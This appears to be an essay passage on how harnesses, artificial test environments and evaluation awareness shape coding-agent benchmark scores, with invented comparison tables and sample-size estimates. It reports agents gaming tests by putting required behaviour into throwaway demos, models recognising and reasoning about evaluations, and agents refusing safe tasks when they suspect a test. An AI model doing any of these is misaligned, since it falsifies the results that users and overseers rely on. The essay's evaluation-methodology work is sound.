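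The minimal adapter doesn't test OpenClaw the way developers use it, although a tester might call this testing the agent as shipped because the adapter interferes with it least. The adapter asks the agent to type out a patch, and few developers ask for that when the agent can edit the files itself.

Even with full adapters, seven harnesses differed by up to 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent had the highest average pass rate on all three models tested. It beat another harness, nanobot, by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

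### Whether artificial surroundings change behaviour

Both kinds of test usually run in a container that no developer has worked in. Details of this environment, such as the folder names that Microsoft's engineers noticed, may affect an agent whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

The checks available to the agent also affect what it builds. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that agents asked to write a software library built too little of it when they had no access to the tests. When they had access, they passed the tests by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing, which the pass rate alone would not show.

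An agent may also work out that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task, such as an unusual high-stakes request, from suspicion caused by the environment around it. It separates the two using records of real Claude Code sessions from the researchers' colleagues. An ordinary bug fix is a plausible request, so the clues in a coding benchmark probably come mostly from the environment, or from a public task that the model has seen before.

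Realistic surroundings are hard to build. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an attempt to re-create 50 real sessions from their opening messages. Two methods made the copies more realistic, one for all four target models and the other for three. Combining the methods did not consistently improve realism further, and the copies were still much less realistic than the originals.

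In a post on situational awareness, OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine behavior rather than capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tracks what the company calls verbalized metagaming, where a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. In the card, OpenAI advises readers to consider the alignment results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

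In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

This finding doesn't show that the model's coding scores are too high or too low. Recognising a test doesn't alone give an agent the skill to fix a bug, and real users also want their bugs fixed. Awareness could still affect a score indirectly if it leads the agent to check its work more carefully, aim at the tests instead of the request, or refuse a task. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, warns that an agent that suspects a safety test may refuse tasks it could complete safely, and that awareness can bias safety results in either direction.

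The finding matters more for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent asks before deleting files or admits that it skipped a step. Testing the product as shipped doesn't solve the problem, because the container and the task can still reveal that it is a test.

A tester could measure how signs of a test affect coding by running the same tasks in a plain container and in a copy of a working developer's environment. Both would need the same tools, permissions and instructions, so that only the signs of a test differed. As with an anchor run, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 220 pairs of trials at a flip rate of 7%. Reading the session records for changes in the agent's behavior would be just as important as comparing pass rates.

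### Three questions with different answers

Much of the dispute is resolved once the tester states which question the test should answer. Suppose a tester compares two coding agents, Alder and Birch, each with its own model and harness. The numbers in this table are invented, and all three tests use the same final tasks.

| Question | Alder | Birch | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
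| What can the model do in a common harness? | 62% | 58% | Alder's model solves more of these tasks in this harness |
| What does a fresh installation do? | 63% | 68% | A new user with these defaults gets more solved by Birch |
| What does the agent do after four weeks with one user? | 74% | 70% | Alder solves more after this kind of history |

Birch's own harness adds 10 points to its model's score, while Alder's adds 1. Four weeks of use then add 11 points for Alder and 2 for Birch. Rankings of the agents without their own harnesses, as shipped, and after four weeks of use can all be correct, but the first would mislead a company choosing a tool for new users.

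To compare two models, the tester runs both in a common harness with the same prompt, tools and limits, with memory off and no plugins loaded. Stripping each product separately still leaves each model in its own harness. Claude Code in bare mode, for example, still has Anthropic's. A stripped product is more useful for comparing different setups of the same agent, as Khatri did when testing instruction files.

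A common harness can also favour one model. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, in a harness that OpenAI had adapted, and 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness. OpenAI's version kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on sessions from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

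Even the ranking of two models can change with the harness. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna led GPT-5.6 Terra by 69.5 to 68.5 in Claude Code, but Terra led by 69.6 to 68.3 in a harness called Goose. Gaps this small could be due to chance. *Pairing Matters* gives a clearer example, in which the ranking depends on the measure. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses, compared with 62 for GLM-4.7-F, but GLM-4.7-F solved 15 tasks in all six and Qwen3-Coder only five. A tester should therefore use at least two harnesses and report the ranking from each if they disagree.

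The tester installs each product on a clean machine with a new account and keeps the default model, reasoning effort and features. Memory is on but empty at the start of each trial, and the agents cannot access published answers. The tester alternates between the two agents during the same hours and records the release, plan, operating system and date. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) also recommends specifying access to tools and tests, the retry policy and how the repository is reset.

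When one agent outscores another as shipped, the result compares whole products, so it can't show whether the model or the harness produced the lead. The lead also may not hold on other kinds of task. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek's model in its own harness scored 5 points above GPT-5.5 in Codex on one set of 45 coding tasks, but the interval for the difference included zero. On another benchmark in the study, the same combination scored below GPT-5.5 in Codex.

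To compare two agents as they would perform after weeks with one user, the tester gives both the same work history and lets each keep its notes and settings. The tester then saves a copy of each agent's state and starts each of that agent's final trials from its saved copy.

Real users would react differently to the two agents, so the agents' histories would be hard to match. Simulated users are easier to control. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) fixes each simulated user's requirements in advance, and a controller decides when to reveal them. A language model writes the user's side of the conversation, and the system records what reached the agent. The same approach could keep two longer histories comparable, though simulated users may not correct or customise an agent as real ones do.

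The number of users limits how precise this last comparison can be, because all of one user's tasks share the same history. Suppose the difference between Alder and Birch varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 users, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so Alder's 4-point lead could easily be chance. Detecting a lead that size with 80% probability would take about 110 users. Giving each user more final tasks would help only up to a point, because the difference between Alder and Birch would still vary from user to user.
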